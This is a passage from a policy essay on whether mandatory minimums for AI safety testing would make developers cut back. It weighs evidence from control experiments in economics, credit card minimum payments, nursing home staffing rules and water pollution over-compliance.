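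The EU Code partly does this, since wider access to a model is one possible trigger for its lighter tests. But those tests can be automated, and the twenty-day example applies only to the full assessment.

According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version of its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and still had not released it to the public four months later. This is the clearest observed case of a long gap between internal and public use, and the delay was Anthropic's choice, not the result of a testing minimum. Even if a minimum of twenty business days delayed a release by its full length, it would create a much shorter gap.

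## Do people cut back when a minimum is imposed?

In Kosfeld and Falk's experiment, one player, the agent, had 120 points and chose how many to transfer to another player, the principal, who received two points for each one transferred. The principal first decided whether to impose a minimum transfer, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group. The players were anonymous and met only once. Each agent named two amounts, one to transfer if the principal imposed the minimum and one if the principal did not.

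The agent is a little like a developer deciding how much to spend on testing that mostly benefits other people. In the textbook model, the principal can't lose by imposing a minimum, because an agent who would have transferred nothing now has to transfer 5 points, and one who would have transferred 30 still transfers 30.

The table draws on accounts of the results by Ploner and colleagues and by Kessler and Leider (2013), in *Finding the Cost of Control*.

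| Minimum | Participants | Average transfer without and with the minimum | How agents reacted | Principals who left the choice free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 140 | 25.1 and 12.2 | Most cut back | A clear majority |
| 10 points | 144 | 23.0 and 17.5 | Most cut back | A clear majority |
| 20 points | 134 | No significant difference | About as many reacted positively as negatively | About half |

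With the 5-point minimum, the share of agents who transferred 5 points or less rose from about 20 percent to about 50 percent. Most principals seem to have expected something like this, since they chose not to impose the two lower minimums.

In *Legitimacy of Control*, Schnedler and Vadovic divide the effect of a minimum into two parts. The direct effect is the increase it forces on agents who would have given less. The indirect effect is any other change in what agents give, and a negative one is the laboratory version of a ceiling effect. In the 5-point group, the direct effect could have raised the average transfer by at most about one point, because only a fifth of agents would have given 5 or less, and the minimum could raise each of their transfers by at most 5. The average still fell by almost 13 points, so the indirect effect must have lowered it by 13 or 14.

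Anchoring is an unlikely explanation for this drop, because each agent knew what the minimum would be when naming an amount for each case. Kosfeld and Falk suggest that agents took the minimum as a sign of distrust, which would make the drop an example of crowding out.

### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers have mostly found a weaker effect. Schnedler and Vadovic repeated the 10-point version with 33 principals in Mannheim. The direct effect added 8.3 points to the average principal's payoff and the indirect effect subtracted 6.9, leaving a gain of 1.4 points that was too small to distinguish from zero. About 37 percent of agents gave less under the minimum, and 18 percent cut their transfer by 10 points or more.

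Kessler and Leider describe a replication by Hagemann (2007) that found no significant harm. The average transfer still fell by 5.3 points, close to the original's 5.5, but Hagemann had only 30 agents in each group, compared with 72 in the original, which may have been too few to confirm an effect of that size. Hagemann also varied the instructions. When the principal left agents free, they gave more if the instructions had said the principal could "force" them to transfer points than if the instructions had said "constrain" or used neutral wording. Hagemann concluded that participants in the original may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

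In the largest replication, Ploner and colleagues used Kosfeld and Falk's software to repeat the 5-point and 10-point versions with 364 students. They ran the experiment once in Jena with students from various subjects, once in Trento with about 60 percent business and economics students, and again in Jena with the same mix as in Trento. Most of the hidden costs were small, and they rarely outweighed the benefit of the minimum. By Kessler and Leider's count, principals lost by imposing a minimum in only one of the three repetitions, and only when the minimum was 5 points.

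The version of this work published in 2012 added a fourth repetition and "largely" confirmed that hidden costs exist. An online atlas of replications lists it under Kosfeld and Falk's study and records the outcome as mixed. Both descriptions are fair, because some agents do cut back, but usually not by enough to leave the principal worse off. No meta-analysis seems to have pooled these experiments, so there is no good estimate of the average effect.

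Ploner and colleagues conclude that the strong original result came from the particular people who took part. Another experiment, by Kessler and Leider with 94 participants at the University of Pennsylvania, is consistent with that. In a version close to the original, the average transfer was 16.4 points without a minimum and 14.9 with a minimum of 4, not a significant difference. Kosfeld and Falk's participants had averaged 25.1 without a minimum in the 5-point group, so they had more room to cut back.

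When asked about imaginary jobs, the students in Jena and Trento said that an employer who controlled them would reduce their motivation, much as people had in the original study. Yet few of them had behaved that way in the game. To investigate, the researchers paid another 228 students the same fee whatever they chose. This time, at both 5 and 10 points, the effort lost when students cut back was greater than the effort gained by imposing the minimum, although the reaction to the 5-point minimum was still much weaker than in the original study.

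So if AI testers said in a survey that a legal minimum would demoralise them, that would be weak evidence of what they would do. But the flat-fee result is slightly worrying, because an employee who plans a testing schedule doesn't pay for the testing, and in that respect is more like the students with nothing at stake.

### Why a low minimum does more harm

As in the earlier example of five developers, a higher minimum forces the least generous agents up further and leaves the others less room to cut. This could explain why the 20-point minimum did no harm in the original experiment, even if agents resented it as much as a lower one. Kessler and Leider provide a better test because they recorded how many people reacted as well as the averages. In their main experiment, 464 participants played 20 rounds with changing partners and sometimes switched roles. Before each round, the two players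 could make a non-binding agreement that whoever became the agent would transfer 40 points, which would leave each of them with 80. The principal could then impose a minimum of 4 points. Another 94 people played with a minimum of 10.

| Among pairs with an agreement | Without the minimum | With the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Average transfer, minimum of 4 | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| Average transfer, minimum of 10 | 29.5 | 28.2 |
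| Share transferring 40, minimum of 4 | 56 percent | 41 percent |
| Share transferring 40, minimum of 10 | 57 percent | 46 percent |

The higher minimum did not significantly lower the average number of points agents gave, but the share who kept to the agreed 40 points still fell by 11 percentage points, close to the fall of 15 percentage points under the lower minimum. The main difference was that the higher minimum made the agents who gave least give more.

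Under the 4-point minimum, about 27 percent of the agents who would have transferred 40 no longer did so. Most of them seem to have dropped to the minimum. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the five developers in the earlier example had a 27 percent chance of dropping to the legal minimum if it would otherwise have tested for longer. Under a 20-day minimum, D and E would together lose about 16 days of testing on average, while A and B would together gain 25. Under a 10-day minimum, C, D and E would together lose about 24 days, and A would gain 5. The 20-day minimum would therefore increase total testing by about 9 days on average, while the 10-day minimum would reduce it by about 19.

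Kessler and Leider also found that a minimum did no harm when the two players had made no agreement. Between 64 and 75 percent of the agents in these pairs transferred 4 points or less when no minimum was imposed, so there was little voluntary effort for a minimum to crowd out. In the basic version of the game, imposing a minimum on these pairs raised the average transfer.

### Who sets the minimum, and for whom

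The most important result for lawmakers comes from a side experiment that Kosfeld and Falk labelled EX10. Every agent had to transfer at least 10 points, but the rules of the game set this minimum rather than the principal. The payoffs were the same as for an agent whose principal had imposed the 10-point minimum. According to Ploner and colleagues, the negative effect disappeared. Agents seem to have objected to what the principal's decision implied about them, not to the restriction itself.

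The three repetitions in Jena and Trento did not include EX10, so its result needs support from other experiments. The two variations in *Legitimacy of Control* provide some. In the first, there was a 50 percent chance that a computer would replace the agent and transfer as little as it could. The principal decided on the minimum without knowing whether she faced the person or the computer, so the person had less reason to take a minimum as an insult. Only 9 percent of agents cut back, compared with 37 percent in the standard version. The indirect effect shrank from 6.9 points to 2.1 and was no longer significant.

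In the second variation, Schnedler and Vadovic changed only the description of the game. The principal began with 20 points and the agent with 110. The agent could give points or take up to 10, and the principal lost two points for each one taken. Every choice led to the same final payoffs as in the standard game, but the minimum now prevented the agent from taking anything. Only 11 percent of agents cut back when the minimum was imposed.

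Schnedler and Vadovic call such minimums legitimate. They assume that people feel guilty if they give less than they think the principal expects. An agent who thinks the minimum is reasonable has no reason to think the principal now expects less, and so gives as much as before. They also mention another explanation, which may be simpler. Nearly all agents in both variations faced a minimum, and most expected it, so they learned little from it about the principal's opinion of them. The experiment had only about 33 agents in each group, too few to determine which explanation is right.

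Kessler and Leider varied who could impose the minimum and on whom. The table shows how a 4-point minimum affected the average transfer when the players had already agreed on 40 points.

| How the minimum came about | Change in average transfer |
|---|---|
| The principal could impose it on the agent | −5.2 |
| One player could impose it on the other before they knew their roles | −9.1 |
| One player could impose it on whichever of them became the agent | −2.3, not significant |
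| Both players had to ask for it | +2.4 |

The harm disappeared when the person choosing the minimum might also have to obey it. When both players had to agree, the minimum appeared to help. These differences are only marginally significant in some of the tests. The result for agreed minimums also calls for caution because it compares cases where the other player asked for a minimum with cases where they did not, and agents who had asked for one themselves gave less if their partner had not. When neither player asked for a minimum, the average transfer was about 27 points, compared with 22 when the other player asked for one. An agreed minimum avoided the resentment that an imposed one caused, but this doesn't show that it was better than having no minimum.

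An older experiment suggests that people can react even to a minimum that nobody in the game chose. Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), whose work Ploner and colleagues describe, gave people $20 and required one group to donate at least $2 of it to charity and another at least $5. To compare the groups fairly, they counted every donation below $5 in the $2 group as $5. Donations in that group were still slightly higher than in the $5 group, so the larger compulsory amount seems to have displaced some voluntary giving.

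### Minimums that apply to a whole group

A safety law covers many developers, and each of them benefits if the others are careful. Economists study a similar situation in public goods games. Each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each member does best by giving nothing.

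*Public Goods and Minimum Provision Levels* (Martinsson and Persson, 2019) compared minimums that a central authority imposed with minimums that the group chose by vote. Both kinds forced free riders to contribute more without reducing what others gave voluntarily. The imposed minimum is the closest laboratory match to a general law, and its result agrees with EX10.

Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2016), in *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level*, also found that it made little difference whether people chose the minimum or had it imposed on them. The minimum again mainly raised low contributions to the required level. But some people who already gave more did cut back, and unexpectedly they cut back much more under a low minimum than under a relatively high one. A low minimum may therefore provoke a stronger reaction, in addition to the arithmetic that makes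 any reaction do more harm. The study also weakens the lesson of EX10, since cutting back did not depend much on whether somebody in the group had chosen the rule.

A minimum can also affect what people consider a fair share. Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt (2017), in *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision*, gave some group members more money than others. They tested three minimums: the same amount for everyone, the same proportion of each person's money, and a larger proportion for richer members. The minimums acted as norms and could raise average contributions, especially when richer members had to give a larger proportion. A testing minimum that grew with a developer's revenue or computing power would follow the same principle.

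In an earlier experiment, Kessler and Leider had pairs play four games in which both players chose their effort and any minimum applied to both. Adding an enforceable minimum to a pair's agreement raised effort or made no difference in three games and reduced it in one. Together with the public goods results, this suggests that a large cut-back is less likely when a rule applies to everyone, though it still happens.

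### From students to AI developers

A law that sets one minimum for every developer resembles EX10 and the game that included a computer, because a careful company can't infer from it what officials think of that company in particular. The law is also meant to protect other people from harm, like the minimum that stopped agents from taking the principal's points. A demand aimed at one company would be closer to Kosfeld and Falk's original game. The EU Code allows both. Its twenty-day example is the same for everyone, but the AI Office could still tell a particular developer that its schedule was too short.

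The Code also resembles an agreed minimum in some ways, since companies commented on the drafts and could choose whether to sign. But they consented less freely than Kessler and Leider's players, because a company that refuses to sign still has to satisfy the AI Act. The arrangement is also less even-handed, because either player in the laboratory could have ended up as the agent, while officials will never have to delay a product of their own.

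Kessler and Leider conclude that a minimum leaves the principal worse off only if four conditions all hold: there is an existing norm of high effort, one side imposes the minimum on the other, the minimum is weak, and the agent rarely imposes minimums on other people. A developer with an ambitious published safety framework probably meets the first condition, since its promises are a bit like the agreement to transfer 40 points. A law that then required only a token amount of testing would meet the third. A very low minimum on top of strong voluntary commitments is therefore the combination most likely to backfire.

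The fourth condition may apply differently to different people inside a company. In the basic version of the game, agents who had rarely imposed a minimum as principals cut their transfers by about 4.5 points when they faced one, while those who had often imposed it hardly reacted. Kessler and Leider suggest that a chief executive could safely control middle managers who control their own staff. By the same logic, the executives who decide release dates may readily accept a legal minimum, while the testers may resent it.

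These experiments differ from an AI company's situation in larger ways. In Mannheim, the agent's 120 points were worth €12, and his only reason to transfer any was concern for a stranger or a sense of fairness. A developer also has lawsuits and bad publicity to fear, so it should be less sensitive than the students were to the insult of having a minimum imposed.

But the students in these games could not use the minimum as a defence in court, and did not have to justify a larger transfer to a finance department while a rival released its product. Those pressures could lead E to stop at twenty days even if everyone there thought the law was fair. The principal could also count every point she received, whereas an official counting days of testing would miss a fall in its quality.

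## Do stated minimums act as anchors where money is at stake?

Every month, credit card customers face a choice like the developer's, and they make it with their own money. The bill states a minimum payment, and the customer can pay anything from that amount up to the full balance. The unpaid part accrues interest, often at about 20 percent a year. If the minimum acts as an anchor, people who see a small one should pay less than they otherwise would.

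### Imaginary bills

In *The Cost of Anchoring on Credit Card Minimum Payments*, Stewart (2009) gave 413 people a mock credit card statement with a balance of £435.76 and asked how much they would pay. One version showed a minimum payment of £5.42, and the other left it out. About 55 percent said they would pay in full, whichever version they saw. The others offered an average of £99 if they saw the minimum and £175 if they didn't. In the anchoring formula given earlier, that difference corresponds to a weight of about 0.45 on the minimum.

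Stewart also asked 248 UK cardholders about their latest real bill. Among those who had paid part of the balance, people with higher minimums tended to pay more, relative to what they owed. The survey can't show that the minimum caused the larger payments, but its result is consistent with the experiment's.

Later online experiments got similar results. *Weighing anchor on credit card debt* (Network for Integrated Behavioural Science, 2018) describes one that stopped people from choosing the minimum and raised their average payment. *Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) reports that hiding the minimum in an online experiment raised payments by 12.4 percentage points as a share of the balance. But the bills in these experiments were imaginary, so participants could promise £175 without having to pay it.

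### Anchored, or short of cash?

*Minimum payments and debt paydown in consumer credit cards* (Keys and Wang, 2019) analyzed records covering a quarter of the US market for general-purpose credit cards and found that customers regularly paid at or near the minimum on 29 percent of accounts. These customers might be anchoring on the minimum, or they might have no more money to spare.

A change in the minimum can help show whether customers are short of money or anchoring on the minimum. Suppose two customers each pay $40 when the minimum is $25. The first has only $40, while the second could afford more but habitually adds $15 to the minimum. If the card company raises the minimum to $35, the first still pays $40 and the second pays $50. Raising it to $45 would be less informative, because both customers would have to pay more or miss the payment.

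Keys and Wang studied what happened when card companies changed their formulas for calculating the minimum. At least 22 percent of the accounts that paid near the minimum, and 9 percent of all accounts, responded in a way that fits anchoring and that a shortage of cash can't explain by itself. (The second figure presumably includes some accounts that usually paid more.)

In the example, the anchored customer pays more when the minimum rises. If developers behaved the same way, raising a testing minimum from twenty days to thirty would lengthen testing even at a company that already did forty. *Perverse Nudges*, an early policy brief by Wang and Keys, reported that higher minimums had instead led some borrowers with large balances to pay less, but their 2016 paper treated this only as a possibility.

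### Hiding the minimum on real accounts

The UK's financial regulator was considering whether to make card companies display the minimum payment less prominently. *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of one version of this idea, with 40,708 people who had just opened a credit card and were setting up automatic payments. Customers could normally choose to pay the minimum, a fixed amount or the full balance each month. The trial removed the minimum from the options some of them saw, though they could still choose a very small fixed amount, which had much the same result.

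The share of customers who set up automatic minimum payments fell from 36.9 percent to 9.6 percent. After seven monthly statements, customers were 23 percent less likely to pay exactly the minimum. But their debt did not fall significantly, either on that card or across all their credit cards.

Guttman-Kenney and colleagues found three reasons why debt did not fall by the 4.5 percent or so that the sign-up choices alone would have predicted. Many people chose a fixed payment only slightly above the minimum, and as their balances grew, the minimum rose to that amount. Others didn't set up automatic payments, and so missed more payments. Those who did set up larger automatic payments made smaller extra payments by hand. A regulator could make a similar mistake with AI testing if it treated a drop in the number of developers stopping at exactly twenty days as a success when most of them had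 moved to twenty-one.

That trial didn't settle whether the minimum anchors people who decide each month how much to pay. Guttman-Kenney tested this with 6,714 customers of an American lender, who mostly paid through its mobile app. The usual payment screen offered the current balance, the statement balance, half the statement balance, the minimum, or any amount the customer typed in. One group didn't see the minimum, and another saw neither the minimum nor the option to pay half. Anyone who entered less than the minimum was warned what the minimum was and could then change the amount.

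| | Minimum shown | Minimum hidden | Minimum and 50 percent option hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice was below the minimum | 34 percent | 53 percent | 64 percent |
| Paid exactly the minimum, third statement | 16 percent | 12 percent | 12 percent |
| Change in share of balance paid, sixth statement | – | −1.3 points | −0.5 points |

Neither of the changes in the last row is statistically significant. Given their standard errors of 1.2 points, hiding the minimum is unlikely to have produced a lasting increase of more than about two points, far less than the 12.4 points in the online experiment. Debt didn't fall either. Some customers who would have paid exactly the minimum paid up to a dollar more.

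### A target instead of an anchor

Guttman-Kenney concludes that customers treat the minimum as a target to reach, and that it doesn't hold their payments down. The first row of the table is the best evidence. When customers couldn't see the minimum, most first tried to pay less than it, then raised their payment after the warning. Some may have entered a tiny amount just to make the app reveal the minimum, but the pattern remained when Guttman-Kenney excluded attempts to pay nothing.

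Another of his tests is less convincing. He found that nearly all the payments closest to the minimum were at or above it, whereas an anchor should leave about half of them below. But customers who pay less than the minimum risk a late fee, so few would do so even if the minimum also pulled down the payments of those who could afford more. The same problem would arise with a legal testing minimum, since hardly any developer would openly report nineteen days of testing when the law required twenty.

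Hiding the minimum made customers less likely to pay an exact multiple of it and more likely to pay a small round sum, but their payments were no larger overall. If lawmakers left the number out of a testing rule, developers might similarly settle on a convenient period, such as two weeks or a month.

The trial has some limits as evidence against anchoring. Its customers had probably seen their minimum on earlier bills, so they may have remembered it even when it was hidden on one screen. They were also poorer than the average cardholder, with typical credit limits of about $290. At some point in the 90 days before the trial, 96 percent had less than $1,001 in their bank accounts. Among the other 4 percent, roughly 270 people, hiding both options raised payments by an estimated 5.9 points. The standard error was 4.6 points, so the true effect in this group could be zero or as large as the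 one in the online experiment.

Some evidence counts against anchoring among people who could pay a little more. About 18 percent of customers had usually paid above the minimum, but by no more than $50. Keys and Wang's account suggests that this group should be especially likely to anchor, yet its payments didn't rise when the lender hid the minimum.

The trial is also relevant to publishing a recommended level of testing above the legal minimum. Offering 50 percent of the balance as an option made customers more likely to choose that amount. For the first few months, it also made them less likely to pay in full, and it didn't raise payments overall. Recommending forty days of testing could similarly lead some developers that would have done thirty to do more, while giving others a reason to stop before sixty.

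Explaining the consequences of low payments doesn't seem to be enough either. Stewart had suggested that a table of repayment scenarios should weaken anchoring. But Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues tested information on statements and in letters and emails with 183,441 UK cardholders and found no reduction in long-run debt (*Do Nudges Reduce Borrowing and Consumer Confusion in the Credit Card Market?*, 2022).

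### Raising the minimum by law

In all these trials, customers still had to pay the minimum, whether or not they could see it. In August 2019, Quebec raised the minimum itself. Card companies had to require a monthly payment of at least 2 percent of the balance on existing cards, rising by half a percentage point a year to 5 percent in 2025. Cards opened from that month on had a 5 percent minimum.

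*Evaluating Credit Card Minimum Payment Restrictions* (Allen, Boutros and Guttman-Kenney, 2026) compared Quebec, where a law required larger minimum payments, with eight provinces that had no such law. After five years, the law had raised the average required payment by $60 a month, or 34 percent. It had also reduced the average debt that people carried from month to month by $407, or 19 percent, whereas hiding the minimum had not reduced debt.

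These averages don't show how people who already paid more than the new minimum reacted, and some may have cut back. But six months after the law took effect, average debt had fallen by $213, while required payments had risen by a total of about $125 over the first seven statements. Given those figures, it is unlikely that people who had been paying more than the minimum cut back by much, unless people were also borrowing much less. Card companies did reduce their lending, so the fall in debt may partly reflect that rather than how people responded to the minimum.

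The law also had drawbacks. About 15 percent more borrowers fell at least 30 days behind with their payments, though serious defaults did not clearly rise. Credit limits were 9 percent lower than they would have been without the law, and companies issued fewer new cards. Just before the law took effect, companies sent existing customers attractive offers to open cards while the old rules still applied. An AI developer could similarly release a model before a new testing rule takes effect.

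The Quebec result may not hold everywhere. Guttman-Kenney cites a Mexican study that found no effect when a lender raised its minimum from 5 to 10 percent, and a Turkish study that found that raising the minimum from 20 to 40 percent, combined with limits on spending, reduced debt.

### What carries over to a testing budget

A customer may spend only a few seconds on a payment and makes a similar choice the next month. Several people argue over a developer's testing budget, so they should be less likely to rely carelessly on the official number. The automatic payments in the UK trial more closely resemble a testing policy that a company writes once and applies to every model. If the first policy copies the legal minimum, later teams may follow it without reconsidering it.

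Lack of cash best explains the low payments in the field trials, but it applies less obviously to the largest AI developers, which have plenty of money. They may still be short of skilled testers, computing power and time before a rival's release. If one of those shortages determines how long a developer tests, hiding or removing the stated minimum won't lengthen its testing. A developer with resources to spare is more like the 4 percent of customers who always had at least $1,001, and the trial provides little evidence about those customers.

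Developer E may be more like the people in Stewart's experiment who paid their balance in full. They had a clear goal, and the printed minimum did not affect how many people did so. If E has a firm reason to test for sixty days, such as a set of experiments that takes that long, a twenty-day minimum will probably not change its plan. But safety testing has no equivalent of a full balance. Stewart cites evidence that people anchor less when they are more certain, which supports the earlier point that new developers are the most likely to rely on the official number.

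## Do firms stop at the minimum? Evidence from regulated industries

Unlike credit card customers, who usually decide alone, AI developers have managers, lawyers and rivals. So do nursing homes, paper mills and carmakers, many of which have faced legal minimums for decades. Their regulators measure different things. American states count the hours that staff spend caring for nursing home residents, which is about as close as any established rule comes to counting days of testing. Water regulators measure a result that depends partly on chance. Carmakers prepare for laboratory tests whose details they know in advance, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hire auditors to measure their pollution.

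### Hours of care in nursing homes

*Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) reports that 39 US states had minimums for nursing staff in nursing homes by 2021. States usually express them in hours per resident day, the hours nursing staff work in a day divided by the number of residents. With a minimum of 3 hours, a home with 100 residents needs 300 hours of work a day. Registered nurses have the most training, followed by licensed practical nurses and then aides, who need only 75 hours of training and cost the least.

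New Mexico and Vermont provide some of the best evidence on nursing homes that were already above the minimum. New Mexico introduced its first minimum for total nursing time, 2.5 hours, in August 2000, and Vermont introduced its first, 3.0 hours, in December 2001. Officials gave little notice, so homes had little chance to adjust in advance. The table covers the 104 homes that stayed open from about two and a half years before the rule to four years after it. The last column gives the change relative to the middle group, whose staffing hardly changed.

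| Staffing before the rule | Homes | Average distance from the minimum | Change after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the minimum | 42 | About 0.2 hours below | +0.31 hours |
| From the minimum to 10 percent above it | 21 | Slightly above | Comparison group |
| More than 10 percent above the minimum | 41 | About 0.9 hours above | −0.30 hours |

The best-staffed homes cut about a third of the nursing time they had been providing above the minimum. Almost as many homes reduced staffing as increased it, and by almost the same amount. With every home weighted equally, average nursing time rose by less than a minute per resident per day.

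Part of this apparent ceiling effect may be regression to the mean. Homes that happen to have unusually high or low staffing in one period will tend to look closer to average later, whatever the law does. This would produce a rise and a fall of similar size, as in the table. The risk is real here because inspectors recorded staffing only once every 9 to 15 months, so each home's starting level is based on just two or three readings. The fall among the best-staffed homes is also not statistically significant when the analysis allows each state its own trend over time.

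Evidence from larger states supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2014) compares California, which raised its minimum to 3.2 hours in 2000, and Ohio, which went from 1.6 to 2.75 hours in 2002, with states that did not change their rules. This comparison helps to rule out national trends. Total nursing time rose by about 5 percent. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, which reviewed this research in 2017, reports that the quarter of homes with the lowest staffing added nurses and aides, while the quarter with the highest staffing kept their nurses but cut their aides' hours.

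Managers at those homes may have decided that they were doing more than they needed to. The homes may also have lost aides to others that suddenly had to hire. An AI testing minimum could draw staff away from some developers in the same way, since skilled testers are scarce. If the law forces Developer A to recruit testers, Developer E may lose some and test less, even though nobody there has lowered their standards.

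These results are closer to Scarpa's model, in which the top firm cuts back. They don't fit Ronnen's prediction that the best firms improve to stay ahead. But nursing homes are a poor test of either model, because both assume that firms compete on price, and government programmes pay for much of nursing-home care.

*Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare* (Matsudaira, 2014) compared California nursing homes that had been below the new staffing minimum, nearly three-quarters of the total, with those that already met it. Staffing rose in the homes below the minimum, but other measures of quality did not improve. If the homes that already complied were cutting staff at the same time, as the ceiling effect in New Mexico and Vermont suggests they might have been, this comparison would overstate how much the law raised staffing.

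### Cheaper hours

The laws in California and Ohio counted an hour of an aide's time the same as an hour of a registered nurse's. Nursing homes responded by relying more on aides, so the share of professional nurses fell. Chen and Grabowski also found that homes cut the hours of staff the laws didn't count, such as cleaners, cooks and people who organise activities. The homes with the most nursing staff made the largest cuts. Between 1999 and 2004, 14 states introduced or tightened minimums for nursing staff, and higher requirements were associated with fewer support staff of every type.

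In nursing homes, a minimum for skilled staff seems to do more good than a minimum for direct-care staff in general. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?* uses national data from 1996 to 2005 and estimates that requiring another half-hour of licensed nurses' time raised the quality of care by 25 percent, mostly because the worst homes improved. Minimums for direct-care staff in general had no significant effect on quality, possibly because homes filled the hours with cheaper, less skilled workers.

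Bowblis (2011), in *Staffing Ratios and Quality*, reports more favourable effects of general minimums. Using inspection records from more than 17,000 nursing homes between 1999 and 2004, he found that higher minimums increased staffing and were associated with fewer pressure sores and fewer breaches of federal standards, but also with more use of catheters and antipsychotic drugs. Homes with few patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, employed fewer licensed nurses after the minimum rose. His possible explanation, quoted by the Center for Medicare Advocacy, is that these homes could not raise the payments they received for non-Medicaid patients to cover the cost of extra staff, so hiring aides may have been the cheapest way to meet the rule.

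Later research has mostly confirmed that minimums increase nursing hours, but not that they reliably improve care. In 2018 California raised its overall minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours and added a minimum of 2.4 hours for aides. Bowblis and Brunt compared California with neighbouring states and found that total nursing time rose by 4.8 percent. Only 3 of the 13 quality measures improved, and two of those results were weak. A year after the change, about 10 percent of homes fell short of the overall minimum and about 30 percent fell short of the minimum for aides.

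The largest recent study, by Werner and colleagues, covers nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the study found that state minimums increased staffing, mostly of practical nurses and aides, without causing closures. LeadingAge's *Health Affairs Staffing Mandates Improve Staffing, Minimal Impact on Finances and Closures* notes that the researchers did not check whether homes paid for the extra staff by cutting other departments. LeadingAge represents care providers, so it has an interest in this question, but Chen and Grabowski's results suggest the question is fair.

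A company could meet a 20-day testing minimum in much the same way, by having junior staff run familiar automated tests and moving its best red-teamers to other work. If the evidence on licensed nurses carries over, regulators should count the scarce, skilled work in testing, even though it is harder to define than a day.

More hours do not always mean better care, however. The homes in New Mexico and Vermont that cut back saw fewer residents develop contractures (stiffening of muscles and joints from lack of movement) and used physical restraints on fewer residents. Two other measures didn't change significantly. The hours they cut may have done little for residents, just as a developer may find far fewer problems on its sixtieth day of testing than on its tenth.

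### Lowering or removing a minimum

If a minimum is holding staffing up, lowering it should let staffing fall. In 2022 Florida cut its minimum for nursing home aides' time from 2.5 hours to 2.0. *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* (Peterson and Jester, 2025) reports that residents received an average of 2.55 hours in April 2021, three minutes above the minimum at the time. By October 2022 the average had fallen to 2.33 hours, less than half the drop the new minimum allowed. Emergency visits and hospital stays increased over the same period.

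The law probably caused some of the fall in staffing, but Peterson and Jester had no comparison group, and the pandemic had made recruiting harder. The industry blames the labour market, according to Central Florida Public Media's *AARP Florida ties rise in nursing home hospitalizations to reduced nurse staffing* (2024). Figures from AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, give this argument some support. Nursing care in Florida fell by 30 minutes per resident per day after 2021, and only 16 minutes of that fall came after the new rules took effect.

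Missouri removed its staffing ratio, and staffing did not decline. The old ratio was probably too low to make much difference. Some people there told researchers that after the change inspectors found it easier to penalise understaffing, because they could apply the federal requirement of "sufficient" staff instead of checking whether a home met a low number. The EU Code's word "adequate" could similarly be stricter than its twenty days, if the AI Office is willing to enforce it. The Center for Medicare Advocacy also records the opposite view, that specific numbers are easier to enforce.

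### Pollution far below the limit

Under the US Clean Water Act, permits limit how much pollution factories and sewage works may discharge. A plant does more than the minimum when it discharges less than its limit. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007) followed 251 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in 28 states over 14 years. It examined suspended solids and biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste uses up in the water.

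The mills' discharges averaged about 30 percent of the limit for solids and just under 40 percent for oxygen demand. In a typical month, about 1 percent of mills broke a limit. The mills reported these figures themselves, but employees who lie risk prison, and reported discharges did not differ significantly when an inspector was there to take samples.

A mill can't fully control its discharges. Many mills clean their wastewater with microorganisms, which respond to temperature, acidity and the weather. About half the violations for oxygen demand came from mills whose typical discharge was below half the limit, so even a large margin did not always prevent a violation.

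Random variation in discharges might alone justify a margin of roughly this size. Across all mills and months, the standard deviation of discharges was about 0.3 times the limit. Under the compliance-margin formula given earlier, a mill with that much variation that accepted a 1 percent risk of a violation would aim for about 30 percent of its limit. The close match is partly luck, though, because the standard deviation includes lasting differences between mills as well as variation within each mill over time.

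Better evidence comes from how mills responded when their state fined another mill. Shimshack and Ward found that the other mills reduced their discharges over the following year, including many that were already far below their limits. Under the textbook baseline, those mills would not have reacted. The fine apparently made the other mills expect the regulator to punish their next accidental violation, so they moved further below their limits. The mills that had broken the rules often cut their discharges by much more than the law required.

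The regulators achieved this with only 39 fines, averaging about $32,700. Resources for the Future's *Improving Clean Water Act Enforcement* reports that, in earlier research on the paper industry, fining at least one mill cut the violation rate at the state's other mills by about two-thirds. Warning letters had no effect. Shimshack and Ward (2018) later estimated that a penalty prevents ten times as many violations when regulators target plants that rarely break the rules. These plants are no more sensitive to punishment than others, but they violate so rarely that the regulator seldom has to impose the penalty it threatens.

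Some of the extra effort arose because mills use the same process to remove both solids and the material that uses up oxygen. A mill worried about breaking one limit therefore also reduces the other pollutant. Something similar could happen in AI testing if a developer improves its elicitation tools to meet a strict requirement on biological weapons and then uses them in its hacking tests.

### Why plants leave such a large margin

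Chance does not seem to explain the whole margin between what plants discharge and what they are allowed to. Horowitz (2001), in *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution*, analysed 764 plants, mostly sewage works. Their usual limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and many discharged about 6. Plants with more variable discharges polluted less on average, as expected if they were leaving room for bad months. But Horowitz estimated that plants would still discharge only about 60 percent of their limit if chance played no part. For a plant at 20 percent of its limit, chance would explain about half of the gap.

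He attributes most of the rest to pressure from local communities. He also suggests that managers may not realise how far they exceed the requirement, because discharges vary so much from month to month. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, likewise found that plants exceeded the requirement by more than they needed for a safety margin, and that plants in richer communities were less likely to break their limits. Between 10 and 25 percent of the plants in the earlier analysis did not exceed the requirement, and some seriously breached it.

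This pressure requires a community that can see the pollution or read about it. Outsiders have a much harder time judging an AI developer's testing.

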